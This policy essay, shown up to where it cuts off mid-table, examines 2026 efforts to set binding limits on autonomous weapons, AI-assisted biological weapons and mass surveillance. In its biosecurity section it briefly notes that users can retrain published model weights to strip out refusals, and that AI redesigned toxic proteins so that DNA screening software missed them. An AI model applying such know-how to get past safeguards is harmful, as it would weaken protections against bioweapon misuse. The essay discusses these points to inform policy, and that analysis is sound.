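Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. Magnus Løvold (2026) wrote in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the US and Russian delegations had deleted or watered down widely supported provisions. He repeated the phrase "death by a thousand paper cuts", which someone familiar with the talks had used to the Washington Post. He did not say which provisions were affected, so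 it is hard to tell how much the text lost. Løvold is also a partisan, as his newsletter belongs to Lex International, a Geneva group that funds and promotes work towards a treaty. Still, his charge fits what both governments have said openly about binding rules, and both consented to whatever remained in the text. Guterres later called the elements a strong foundation.

### The 163 votes

On 29 October, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly in New York adopted a resolution urging states to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. The committee deals with disarmament, and every UN member has a vote in it. The resolution passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

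The number of states voting in favour has hardly changed since the committee took up the subject, but they have asked for more in each resolution. The first, in 2023, requested a report from the Secretary-General and passed by 164 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations. A year later the Assembly set up informal consultations in New York. It did not order negotiations because a few states, "notably the United States, vigorously opposed doing so", according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). The next text called on the CCW to finish its list of elements with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

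The United States voted for the 2023 resolution and against the one in 2026. India voted against the 2023 resolution and was not among the five countries that opposed the 2026 one, but Lex International still counted it among the main opponents of negotiations that September. China says it favours a binding agreement "when conditions have matured", a position that Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

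A First Committee resolution goes on to the full Assembly, where the count can shift a little. In 2025 the resolution on autonomous weapons received 156 votes in favour in the committee and 164 in the plenary, where 6 states voted against and 7 abstained, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The plenary vote was on 1 December. In 2026 the plenary adopted the committee's text on abolishing nuclear weapons on 3 December, according to Jiji Press's *U.N. Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). No 2026 plenary count on autonomous weapons seems to have appeared by then.

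### Twenty-five days in 2027

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had put a plan to the CCW two weeks before the vote in New York. They wanted an expert group, open to all parties, to negotiate a new protocol in Geneva during 2027. The group would meet for three sessions totalling 25 days and would have to deliver a draft to the parties' annual meeting later that year. The CCW is a framework with separate protocols for particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, and the new one would have been its sixth.

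The seven did not name any weapons to ban or restrictions to impose. On substance, they proposed only that the talks build on the elements agreed in September. This was sensible, because a dispute over substance would have made it easier to refuse the talks. The timetable was also less rushed than it may look. Diplomats settled the landmine treaty in Oslo in under three weeks, though they had a full Austrian draft to start from and the governments most opposed to the treaty were absent.

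The two sides' public positions differed on both pace and legal form. In early October, the United States had proposed five years of work on a non-binding text, while the Red Cross and campaigners wanted binding rules within a year.

### The Review Conference of November

The Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November and stopped before noon. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reported that Russia blocked the agenda by objecting to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. DPA described a narrower demand, that observers speak only at the end of the session, and reported that no other state supported it. Excélsior had reported beforehand that Moscow wanted to stop the EU from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the meeting. A Russian delegate complained of the EU's "politically motivated statements"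 and also assured the conference of Russia's "full, positive and constructive support".

Several planned formal meetings did not take place. The parties did not hold their regular review of how states carry out the existing protocols, which cover weapons used heavily in current wars.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold reports that early in the week a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording that someone has not accepted. Over the next day and a half, the wording changed as follows.

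| When | Wording in the draft | What it would have meant |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | "negotiate" a binding "protocol" by 2028 | Treaty talks with a deadline |
| Thursday evening | "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Possibly no treaty, and possibly no negotiation |
| Friday afternoon | negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law | A binding form, with new rules only "where appropriate" |
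| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol" | A mixed text that would probably become a treaty |
| Later that night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | A mixed text, with no presumption about its form |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Negotiation over bans, with their legal force undecided |
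| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Work on a text, with no mention of bans and no agreed legal force |

The conference adopted the last version. According to reports, Russia had rejected both the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation had told others that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations.

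The loss of "protocol" probably matters more than the loss of "negotiate", which drew the most attention. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" rather than "negotiate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the committee had produced a treaty. Its mandate specified a convention, whereas the CCW group has to write an "instrument", which could be a treaty, a set of guidelines or a political declaration.

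The experts have a two-year mandate to develop the instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. According to UA.News' *Wielka Brytania popiera dokument ONZ o broni autonomicznej*, the British defence minister Luke Pollard told parliament that the questions before them are how existing law applies to these weapons, what measures would help states carry it out, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. All three questions start from existing law, and the experts could conclude that it needs no change.

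### Two readings of the result

Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted, a process without commitments in which either can veto binding rules. The Red Cross said it "regrets" that the conference did not agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

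Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". She admitted that Guterres had wanted a binding agreement concluded by the end of 2026, but said "we at least have a mandate" to produce a text within two years, Anews reported. She added that a binding agreement was still possible. She also called the missed review of the existing protocols "very unfortunate", according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, was more upbeat. He expected the mandate to help settle which autonomous weapons to ban and which to regulate, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

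Nakamitsu and Thöni have institutional reasons to defend the forum, and Løvold has reasons to condemn it. Thöni's hope goes beyond the adopted wording, which lost its reference to prohibitions and restrictions about an hour before the end. But Løvold overstates the American success. In October he predicted that the two powers would push for voluntary measures, a veto and no firm deadline. They got the veto but no commitment to voluntary measures, and the United States had to accept two years after asking for five. By Løvold's own account, only Russia refused the final formulas on the last night, though the American delegation had helped weaken the text earlier and may have been content to let Russia refuse.

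In the five years since 2021, the parties have moved from agreeing to discuss autonomous weapons to agreeing to draft a text about them.

### The objectors' case

Opponents of a treaty rightly say that the laws of war already cover these weapons. An army that sends an autonomous weapon into a crowded market commits the same crime as one that shells it. Britain long held that existing law was enough, and the American delegation argued in 2021 that a non-binding text could clarify what the law requires.

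The argument that existing law is enough seems the weakest objection to a treaty. That law was written for commanders who know roughly what they are about to hit. It does not specify how much a commander must know about a weapon that will select its own target an hour later. Each government can set that standard in its own favour, and some will allow commanders to know very little. States also made specific rules for mines and blinding lasers, even though general law already covered them.

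The argument from military benefit is better. Pollard said that autonomous systems can reduce the danger to a force's own personnel and help it operate where an enemy tries to keep it out. Defenders of these weapons add that a machine does not panic or take revenge, and may hit what it aims at more often than a frightened soldier. If they are right, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

The two-part rule is mostly consistent with this argument for strikes on vehicles, missiles and radars, because it lets armies use autonomy against such targets. The dispute is mainly about weapons that target people. Accurate aim does not help if the weapon has picked the wrong person, and nobody has published battlefield data showing that software picks better than soldiers do. Makers of cluster munitions also promised that their newer models would be highly reliable, and field evidence did not support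 them. This is a reason to doubt the claim about software, but it does not prove that the claim will always be false. The case for banning a drone that accurately targets people has to rest on the ethical argument, and governments that do not share that view are unlikely to give up a useful weapon because of it.

Opponents also say that rivals will cheat or stay out. This objection has particular force in Ukraine, where jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone. A drone that can finish the attack by itself is therefore more useful, and Ukrainian manufacturers are pushing to develop autonomous swarms. A government in that position will not readily accept a limit that Russia rejects.

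Supporters reply that these weapons are cheap and will spread beyond armies. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or build some of them. Great powers therefore have their own reasons to want limits. That is a good argument for controlling production and sales, but a country that gives up the weapons could still face a rival army that has them. Some countries left the landmine treaty once they thought they might have to fight Russia. An autonomous weapons treaty could avoid some of these departures by exempting vehicle-hunting munitions and air defence, so that members would give up only the weapons that select people as targets. It is not yet clear whether armies can manage without those, and it may become less clear as jamming spreads.

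### Whether only a treaty will do

Alexander Blanchard, who studies military AI at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argues against treating a treaty as the only choice. A practical reason to agree is that governments can act without Russia's consent. They can write limits into their own military doctrine, refuse to buy weapons that fail them, and attach conditions to exports. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already obliges its parties to check whether a new weapon is lawful before they use it, and they could publish how they do this for autonomous weapons. Diplomats who count everything short of a treaty as failure may neglect work that could protect people sooner.

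At a summit in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding text on the responsible use of AI by armed forces. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a similar text, and the United States and China were not among them. Strained relations between Washington and its allies may explain part of the drop. Even so, governments that favour a treaty have little reason to think that dropping the demand for binding rules would win over Washington.

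The 35 signatures and the 163 votes in New York are not alternatives, either, because a government that signs a voluntary text accepts, at least on paper, something about its own forces, while one that votes for negotiations can wait to see the result before accepting anything.

### The routes that remain

The CCW process is the only one that already has a mandate and the only one that includes the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. In 1995 its parties agreed by consensus to ban blinding lasers before any army had used them widely, and the United States, Russia and China all later joined that protocol. But several armies want autonomous drones, while few wanted blinding lasers very much. An objecting state also has two chances to use its veto under the new mandate, first when the experts try to agree on a text and again when the parties decide whether to make it a protocol.

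Russia or the United States could also allow a protocol to be adopted and then not join it. Their resistance suggests they expect it to put pressure on them even if they don't join.

A mandate from the General Assembly would remove the veto. The Assembly started the talks on the nuclear weapons ban by majority vote, and 163 votes would be far more than it needed. Talks under the Assembly would include the UN members outside the CCW, which has only 128 parties. As Human Rights Watch pointed out, they could also cover human rights, arms races and the spread of weapons, which have had less attention in Geneva. In 2024 the sponsors left out a mandate in the face of American opposition. The United States now votes against the milder texts too, so the sponsors have less to gain by accommodating it.

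However, many of the 163 voted for negotiations but not for moving them out of Geneva. Norway, Ireland and Brazil have led the effort for talks, but France, Germany and Britain have so far worked within the CCW, and the new mandate gives them a defensible reason to wait until 2028. Unless the sponsors reopen the matter sooner, their next opportunity will be the First Committee's regular session in October 2027. By then the experts will be about halfway through their work, and governments will know better whether Russia is prepared to discuss prohibitions at all.

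A group of states could instead negotiate a treaty at a separate conference, as Canada did for mines and Norway for cluster munitions. They could begin at once and write the two-part rule without weakening it. The 163 votes are a poor guide to how many states would join. Løvold counts 130 countries that have signalled support for a new treaty. Nearly 100 pushed for quick binding rules in Geneva, at least 50 called for a strict timetable, and about a dozen asked for a one-year deadline. These figures come from different occasions and do not measure the same thing, but support shrinks as the request becomes more specific. A treaty that began with the dozen would have little effect on the battlefield until states that make or buy such weapons joined.

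The routes can be combined. A few governments could draft a full treaty text now, put it to the experts in Geneva, and take it elsewhere if Russia blocks it. Drafting now would also shorten the delay if the CCW fails in 2028. Løvold wrote on the day the conference ended that states serious about protecting people would have to pursue the rules elsewhere. As of early December, no government seems to have invited the others to do so.

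## Bioweapons: an existing ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) outlawed biological weapons half a century ago, and no government today claims a right to own them. But the convention has no inspectors and puts no direct duties on companies. Campaigners' demands therefore differ from those on autonomous weapons. They want a way to check that states keep the ban, and rules for companies whose products might help someone break it.

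Almost every state belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention. The UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention* lists 189 parties. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Biological weapons and health security threats* gives 190, after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025. Israel has never signed, and Egypt signed but has not ratified.

### A ban defined by purpose

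Under Article I of the BWC, parties promise never to make, store or obtain biological agents or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", unless the kind and amount suit a peaceful purpose such as medicine. The article also bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. It does not list forbidden germs. For example, a clinic may keep the tiny amounts of botulinum toxin it needs to treat muscle spasms, but a government breaks the treaty if it holds the same toxin in bulk with no medical use to explain it.

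Because the ban is defined by purpose, it covers techniques its drafters had never heard of. A pathogen designed with AI is still a biological agent, so making one as a weapon is as illegal as growing anthrax for the same purpose. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, applies this reasoning to AI-designed pathogens, gene editing and automated laboratories.

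Article I of the BWC does not mention using biological weapons, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 already prohibited. In 1996, the BWC's parties agreed at one of their five-yearly review conferences that Article I also covers use. They can therefore clarify the treaty's meaning without amending it, provided none of them objects.

The treaty is much vaguer about people who supply help. Article III forbids parties to help any state, group or organisation make the weapons, and Article IV obliges each party to prohibit and prevent them on its own territory. But an AI model is not a biological agent, and a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot has not designed it for hostile purposes. Each government's reading of the word "prevent" determines whether that company must test the chatbot, or whether a DNA supplier must check its customers. A government can make bioweapons a crime, ignore both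 kinds of company, and say that it complies. Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires all UN members, including those outside the BWC, to keep such weapons from non-state groups and to control related materials, but it also lets each government decide which controls are adequate.

### No inspectors and a staff of four

The Soviet Union helped draft the BWC, ratified it, and then ran a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of employees. Boris Yeltsin admitted this in 1992. A party that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. The UN Secretary-General can investigate only alleged use of a weapon.

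The Chemical Weapons Convention has an organisation in The Hague with about 500 staff, many of whom inspect chemical plants. The BWC has a four-person Implementation Support Unit in Geneva. The European Leadership Network's *Sounding the alarm on AI enhanced bioweapons* calls the unit "severely under-resourced". It collects annual reports in which parties describe their high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and defence research. Only just over half of the parties send one, and nobody checks whether the reports are true.

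Biological weapons have nonetheless not spread as widely as many people feared in the 1970s. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the independent monitor Richard Guthrie, gives the BWC much of the credit. That claim is hard to test, because armies had also found biological weapons unpredictable and had other weapons to rely on.

### Why the inspection protocol failed

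The parties have tried once to add inspections. After the Soviet and Iraqi programmes came to light, an Ad Hoc Group of all interested parties began work on a binding protocol in 1995. In March 1997 it recorded 38 new working papers at a single session (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997). By 2001 its chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a draft of about 200 pages. Under it, states would have declared their most relevant facilities, and staff of a new organisation would have visited a random selection of these. Any party could have asked for an investigation of a suspicious site or outbreak.

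In July 2001 the United States rejected the text. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the visits would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence secrets and confidential business data. The first objection had some merit. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, explains that companies make medicines with the same equipment and processes that a weapons programme would use, so an observer cannot easily tell the two apart. Some specialists now doubt that true verification is possible. But addressing one objection would have worsened the other, because a visit thorough enough to catch more cheats would also expose more secrets.

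Several delegations wanted to carry on without Washington. But the group worked by consensus, and that rule brought it to a halt, as Guthrie recalled in CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). The supporters could still have taken Tóth's text to a separate conference, as Canada had done with landmines four years earlier, but no government did. A country that clears its mines protects its own people whoever else joins, whereas an inspection treaty without the United States would have sent inspectors only to countries that volunteered and left the world's largest biotechnology industry unchecked.

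### The working group since 2022

The parties did not negotiate on verification again for two decades. In December 2022 a review conference set up a working group to develop measures to strengthen the treaty, "including possible legally binding measures". In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, Littlewood and Lentzos (2024) trace the renewed interest partly to Russia's allegations that year of American and Ukrainian biological weapons activity, which the treaty provided no means to settle. The group covers seven topics, from verification to scientific cooperation with poorer countries, and it too decides by consensus.

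The group had hoped to finish in 2025, but when its seventh session closed that December, delegates had agreed on about half of the draft report. The share rose to 75% in February 2026, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026), and to 93.5% by the end of the August session. These figures measure the amount of agreed text, not its importance. All of the agreement is provisional, so states can withdraw their support for any paragraph if the report as a whole fails.

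Even if states adopted the draft in full, it would not create inspections. It would set up a permanent body to advise on scientific developments, a permanent mechanism to channel aid for peaceful biology, and another working group to develop compliance and verification measures. Supporters see the two permanent bodies as the start of the institution that the BWC never had.

Delegates have also left some of the hardest questions until last, including whether the new bodies could decide anything without unanimity. Guthrie identifies Iran and Russia as the delegations that have objected in recent sessions, but his account of August shows that the United States objected too. The US raised questions about the words "legally binding", resisted letting donors that are not states parties, such as the EU, pay into the aid fund, and was the only delegation to refuse a compromise on how to select scientific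 experts.

An older dispute over exports divides the middle powers. Exporting countries want to be free to refuse sales of laboratory equipment that might help a weapons programme, while some importing countries want a right to challenge refusals. The chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, asked Australia, Cuba and the Netherlands, and later India and Norway, to find common wording. Delegates settled part of the dispute, but NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) still described transfer controls as deeply contested in September.

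The last five days of negotiation run from 7 to 11 December 2026, just before the parties' annual meeting. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, said in August that he was optimistic but that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". A few delegates have started asking whether another forum would work better. Guthrie suggests the Geneva Protocol, which has no clause on aid for states to dispute. States could use it to improve investigations of alleged attacks, but it bans only the use of weapons, so it is a poor basis for inspecting laboratories.

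### Trump's AI verification system

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The remark attracted attention because the United States had resisted binding verification since 2001. Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel urged other governments to treat the speech as a political opportunity, whatever the proposal's technical merits, and warned that the opportunity would soon pass.

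Little followed. That autumn, American diplomats at the UN invited other countries to join the initiative, and on 15 December officials from four departments held a lunchtime event in Geneva. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a critical account by a specialist who attended, reported that the State Department's Thomas DiNanno proposed using AI to help countries complete their annual reports, flag worrying research and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification only in his final paragraph and did not connect it with AI. The United States submitted no working paper, and the administration was short of people to develop one. According to UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons*, which relays a Washington Post report, the administration sharply cut a White House biosecurity team of about 30 and at times had no one working only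 on the subject.

AI could help verify compliance with the ban. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, reported that researchers in Hamburg are testing software that detects when a bacterial strain in an industrial plant no longer matches its expected "fingerprint", which might mean that somebody has swapped it for a harmful one. But the software needs measurements from inside the plant, which a government has to allow. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that AI cannot create a verification regime that the parties have not agreed to.

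A shared system would also be hard to trust, especially for a government it accused. In CBW Events' *The Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), Guthrie asks whether governments would train it on classified information that might then leak, and whether they would believe an accusation when nobody can see how the system reached it.

### How much AI helps someone make a weapon

The best direct evidence on chatbots is from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience safe tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use leading language models. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

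This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no help, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical individual task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit). The trial cannot show what newer models do, or how much any model helps a trained biologist. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early December.

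Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of its Claude Opus 5.5 model points to greater risk. The company concluded that the model reaches its threshold for seriously helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapons, but not its threshold for helping more capable groups make novel and far more destructive ones. This does not contradict the trial, which tested models about a year older. The evidence also differs in kind, because such assessments draw heavily on written tests and expert judgement, and a cautious developer may treat a model as dangerous because it cannot rule the danger out. Outside checks are only beginning. SecureBio, a non-profit, described its review of the biological part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report as the first of its kind, in a summary carried by Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*.

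Specialised tools that design proteins or whole genomes are a separate concern. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) reports that there were fresh calls for an international agreement in August 2026, after news that American researchers had designed new viruses with AI. The viruses infect only bacteria. A team at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a Californian research centre, had already described such work in September 2025, in which 16 of about 300 designs produced working viruses. Experts with a good laboratory did this work, so design tools may add most to the abilities of people who are already dangerous, such as scientists in a state programme.

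Lewis, who writes for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and that AI does not make them easier to use. The trial gives little support to the claim that they are easy to make, since more than nine in ten participants failed at much simpler tasks. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with money and trained scientists, also failed to kill anyone when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993. Lewis is more convincing on the difficulty of using them, because an army that releases a contagious disease may well infect its own side, though that would not deter a sect that wanted everyone to die.

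### Where a binding rule could act

Anyone making a pathogen with AI needs a model or a design tool, and then usually DNA made by someone else. States can regulate the companies that supply these things without inspecting military laboratories. Middle powers host some of these companies, but other countries also have suppliers at every stage.

| Point of control | Companies and institutes in middle powers | What the law requires | What a non-member could still supply |
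|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Mistral (France), Cohere (Canada), Google DeepMind's London offices (American-owned) | EU: developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce severe risks. South Korea: similar duties for the largest models. Britain: no equivalent law | American and Chinese chatbots, over the internet |
| Open-weight models and biological design tools | Mistral, Cohere, the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), many European universities | EU: the most powerful open models have the same safety duties; models made only for research are exempt. Britain: no specific duty | Downloads from any country, and copies already in circulation |
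| DNA orders | Eurofins (Luxembourg), Bioneer and Macrogen (South Korea) | EU: no screening duty in force; the Commission proposed one in December 2025. Britain: voluntary guidance since 2024 | DNA by post from American, Chinese or other suppliers |
| Benchtop synthesisers | DNA Script (France), Kilobaser (Austria) | EU, Britain and other members of the Australia Group: export licences for the most capable machines | Machines and chemicals made elsewhere |

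The EU's AI Act has the widest reach of these laws because it applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. But it falls well short of a behavioural red line, because a developer must test its model and reduce the risk but does not have to show that the model will refuse every dangerous request. Companies reduce the risk by training models to refuse such requests and by filtering conversations.

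Such safeguards offer little protection once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Users can retrain the model to drop its refusals, and nobody can recall the copies. Most biological design tools are open in this way, and many take so little computing power to train that rules based on computing power don't cover them. UNIDIR reported that RAND, an American research organisation, grades such tools by risk to flag the worst without restricting the rest. RAND's September 2025 assessment, produced with the British Centre for Long-Term Resilience, put 13 of 57 tools in the highest category, and eight of those were fully open.

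A general ban on publishing design tools would be a mistake. Most people use them to look for medicines and enzymes, and scientists in poorer countries depend on free ones, so a ban would also worsen the dispute over access that already stalls the BWC talks. A rule could instead require testing before release and hold back only tools or training data that clearly help with dangerous viruses. The developers of Evo 2, an American genome model, voluntarily took a similar step by excluding viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. A determined group could add the data later, but doing so would take skill and time.

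DNA suppliers are probably the best place for a binding rule, because a design can't infect anyone until someone makes it. To screen an order, a supplier compares it with known dangerous sequences and confirms that the customer is real and has a legitimate reason to buy. Many large suppliers already do both, at a cost that competitors who skip screening avoid. A customer whom one company turns away can try another, so one careless supplier can undermine a voluntary system. American policy has relied mainly on making screening a condition of federal research grants, and in May 2025 Trump ordered officials to rewrite the rules.

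The treaty should not list the sequences to screen for. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software no longer recognised many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. A list fixed by treaty would have stayed out of date until every party agreed to change it. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) calls pathogen watchlists and site inspections increasingly inadequate for similar reasons. Parties could accept a binding duty to screen and leave the method to a technical body, such as IBBIS, a Geneva non-profit that gives suppliers free screening software.

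Benchtop synthesisers let a laboratory make its own DNA and so avoid a supplier's checks. Current machines make only fairly short pieces, which limits the danger for now. A government could require manufacturers to build the same screening into the machines and to check who buys them. It could also regulate the special chemicals that many of them need. The Commission's proposal covers these machines as well as DNA orders, but it will not bind anyone until the European Parliament and the member governments pass it.

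A coalition could put some pressure on DNA suppliers outside it by regulating its own buyers. If the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea let their universities and companies buy only from suppliers that screen orders, an American or Chinese supplier would have to screen or lose those customers. But it could still sell unscreened DNA to everyone else, and a would-be attacker could move to a country with no such law.

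### Whether this is the easiest line to agree

Supporters of red lines have good reason to think biology is the most promising of the three fields, because no major power needs to be persuaded that biological weapons are wrong. Trump made a proposal that Russia praised, and China's arms control paper of November 2025 calls for a binding protocol with "an effective verification mechanism". The major powers have no such consensus on autonomous weapons or surveillance.

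But in fifty years of agreement on the ban, there has not been a single inspection under the BWC. Each government seems to support verification in general but object to the version proposed. Lewis thinks an agreement on AI and bioweapons would require a shared sense of danger, a shared decision to act on it, and few participants. He doubts that the first two exist. He adds that any agreement without China would have limited value, and that China might join talks to slow American companies down.

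Some of his history is wrong. He writes that biological weapons have only been used in a salad bar and a subway car. Japan's army used them in China during the Second World War, and anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001. The famous attack on the Tokyo subway used nerve gas, which is a chemical weapon. His example of how hard it is to verify a biological site from a distance, the Sudanese factory that American missiles destroyed in 1998, was also a suspected chemical weapons plant. His general point holds without these cases, because a state can hide a biological programme in ordinary buildings and outsiders can't confirm it without that state's consent.

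The objection applies mainly to programmes run by governments. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* says Russia and North Korea are known to have active offensive programmes. This is also the official American view, and Russia denies it. Screening would do little to stop either country, since a state can make its own DNA and train its own models. A binding rule on suppliers would work mainly against individuals and small groups, whom the American, Russian and Chinese governments all have reason to fear. Those governments would also have to reveal much less than under the 2001 protocol, because auditors would visit DNA companies and AI developers instead of defence laboratories.

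That makes a rule on suppliers easier to agree on than inspections, but it would still be difficult. The great powers would want exemptions for their own military research, and the United States would probably resist binding duties on its AI companies. The BWC's parties could state at the 2027 review conference that the duty to "prevent" in Article IV includes screening DNA orders and testing AI models, much as they settled in 1996 whether the convention covers use. Any one party could block that statement. Middle powers with DNA companies could still pass matching laws at home without the other parties' agreement.

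## Mass surveillance: a harm that governments do at home

A government that bans mass surveillance mainly restrains itself. Under an arms treaty, a state gives up a weapon partly because its neighbours give up theirs. If France stopped tracking people in France, nobody there would be safer from the Chinese police, and the French interior ministry would lose a tool. Without that reciprocity, pressure for a ban has to come from courts, parliaments and voters inside each country.

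Governments do have something to trade when they spy on each other's people. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, leaked documents about American and British interception. Brazil and Germany responded by sponsoring a UN General Assembly resolution on privacy in the digital age, which passed without a vote. But Germany was also intercepting foreigners' communications abroad, and in 2020 its constitutional court ruled that the law governing this interception violated their basic rights.

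Many countries that might lead a coalition practise bulk collection, gathering communications in volume and searching them afterwards. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights counted at least seven European states that openly did so: Britain, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland. Canada and Australia share intercepted material with the United States, Britain and New Zealand. These governments could easily sign a ban on "mass surveillance" that left the term vague, but would probably refuse one that covered their own programmes.

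### A definition and four cases

None of the main treaties defines mass surveillance. A workable definition could require three conditions to be met together. First, a public authority obtains or analyses data about a whole population, or about everyone in a place or on a network. Second, it has no grounds to suspect most of those people individually. Third, software identifies them or infers things about them, such as where they go, whom they know or what they believe.

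Bulk interception under a warrant is the hardest case, because whether it meets the definition depends on what the agency does with the data. The agency taps a cable that carries millions of people's messages, filters the traffic with search terms such as a phone number, and keeps what matches. If it instantly discards everything else, it learns little about most senders, so the practice arguably falls outside the definition. An agency that stores records of who contacted whom, and uses software to map everyone's relationships, falls inside. AI makes this broader practice cheaper, because a language model can read messages that no agency ever had enough analysts to read.

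Face recognition at a single event usually falls just short of mass surveillance. In 2017 and 2018, South Wales Police scanned crowds and compared each face with a list of several hundred people it was looking for. It deleted faces that matched no one on the list almost immediately. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled the scanning unlawful, largely because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to put on the list and where to place the cameras. But the court also accepted that the intrusion on Bridges was proportionate, which suggests that this kind of scanning needs strict rules on lists and locations rather than an outright ban.

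However, a government can get round the condition about suspicion by banning a peaceful gathering, which makes everyone who takes part a suspect. In 2025 Hungary let its police use face recognition to identify people at banned assemblies, while it was moving to ban Budapest's Pride march. A definition therefore has to exclude suspicion based only on taking part in a peaceful gathering.

Face recognition across a city meets all three conditions. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police identified him from pictures online and arrested him in the metro a few days later, apparently with the help of face-recognition cameras, which had to scan other passengers' faces to find his. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

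Older laws do not cover AI analysis of purchased data. In the United States, police generally need a warrant to get a phone's location history from the network operator, under a 2018 Supreme Court ruling. But data brokers collect similar records from apps and sell them. Anthropic complained in February 2026 that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. In a court brief the following month, ACLU and CDT (2026), two American civil liberties groups, described how widely the Pentagon and other agencies collect data, and warned about applying AI to it. The definition covers analysis as well as collection, so it applies to a government that buys its data, which a ban on "interception" or "collection" would not.

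The definition is also too broad. A tax office that compares everyone's declared income with bank records meets all three conditions, and so does a road toll that reads every number plate, but few people want to prohibit either. Drafters would have to exempt such systems according to their purpose, and also stop police and intelligence agencies from using the data. Without that second rule, governments could use the exempt systems for the surveillance the ban is meant to prevent.

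### What the existing rules forbid

| Rule | Operative words | Exemption | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
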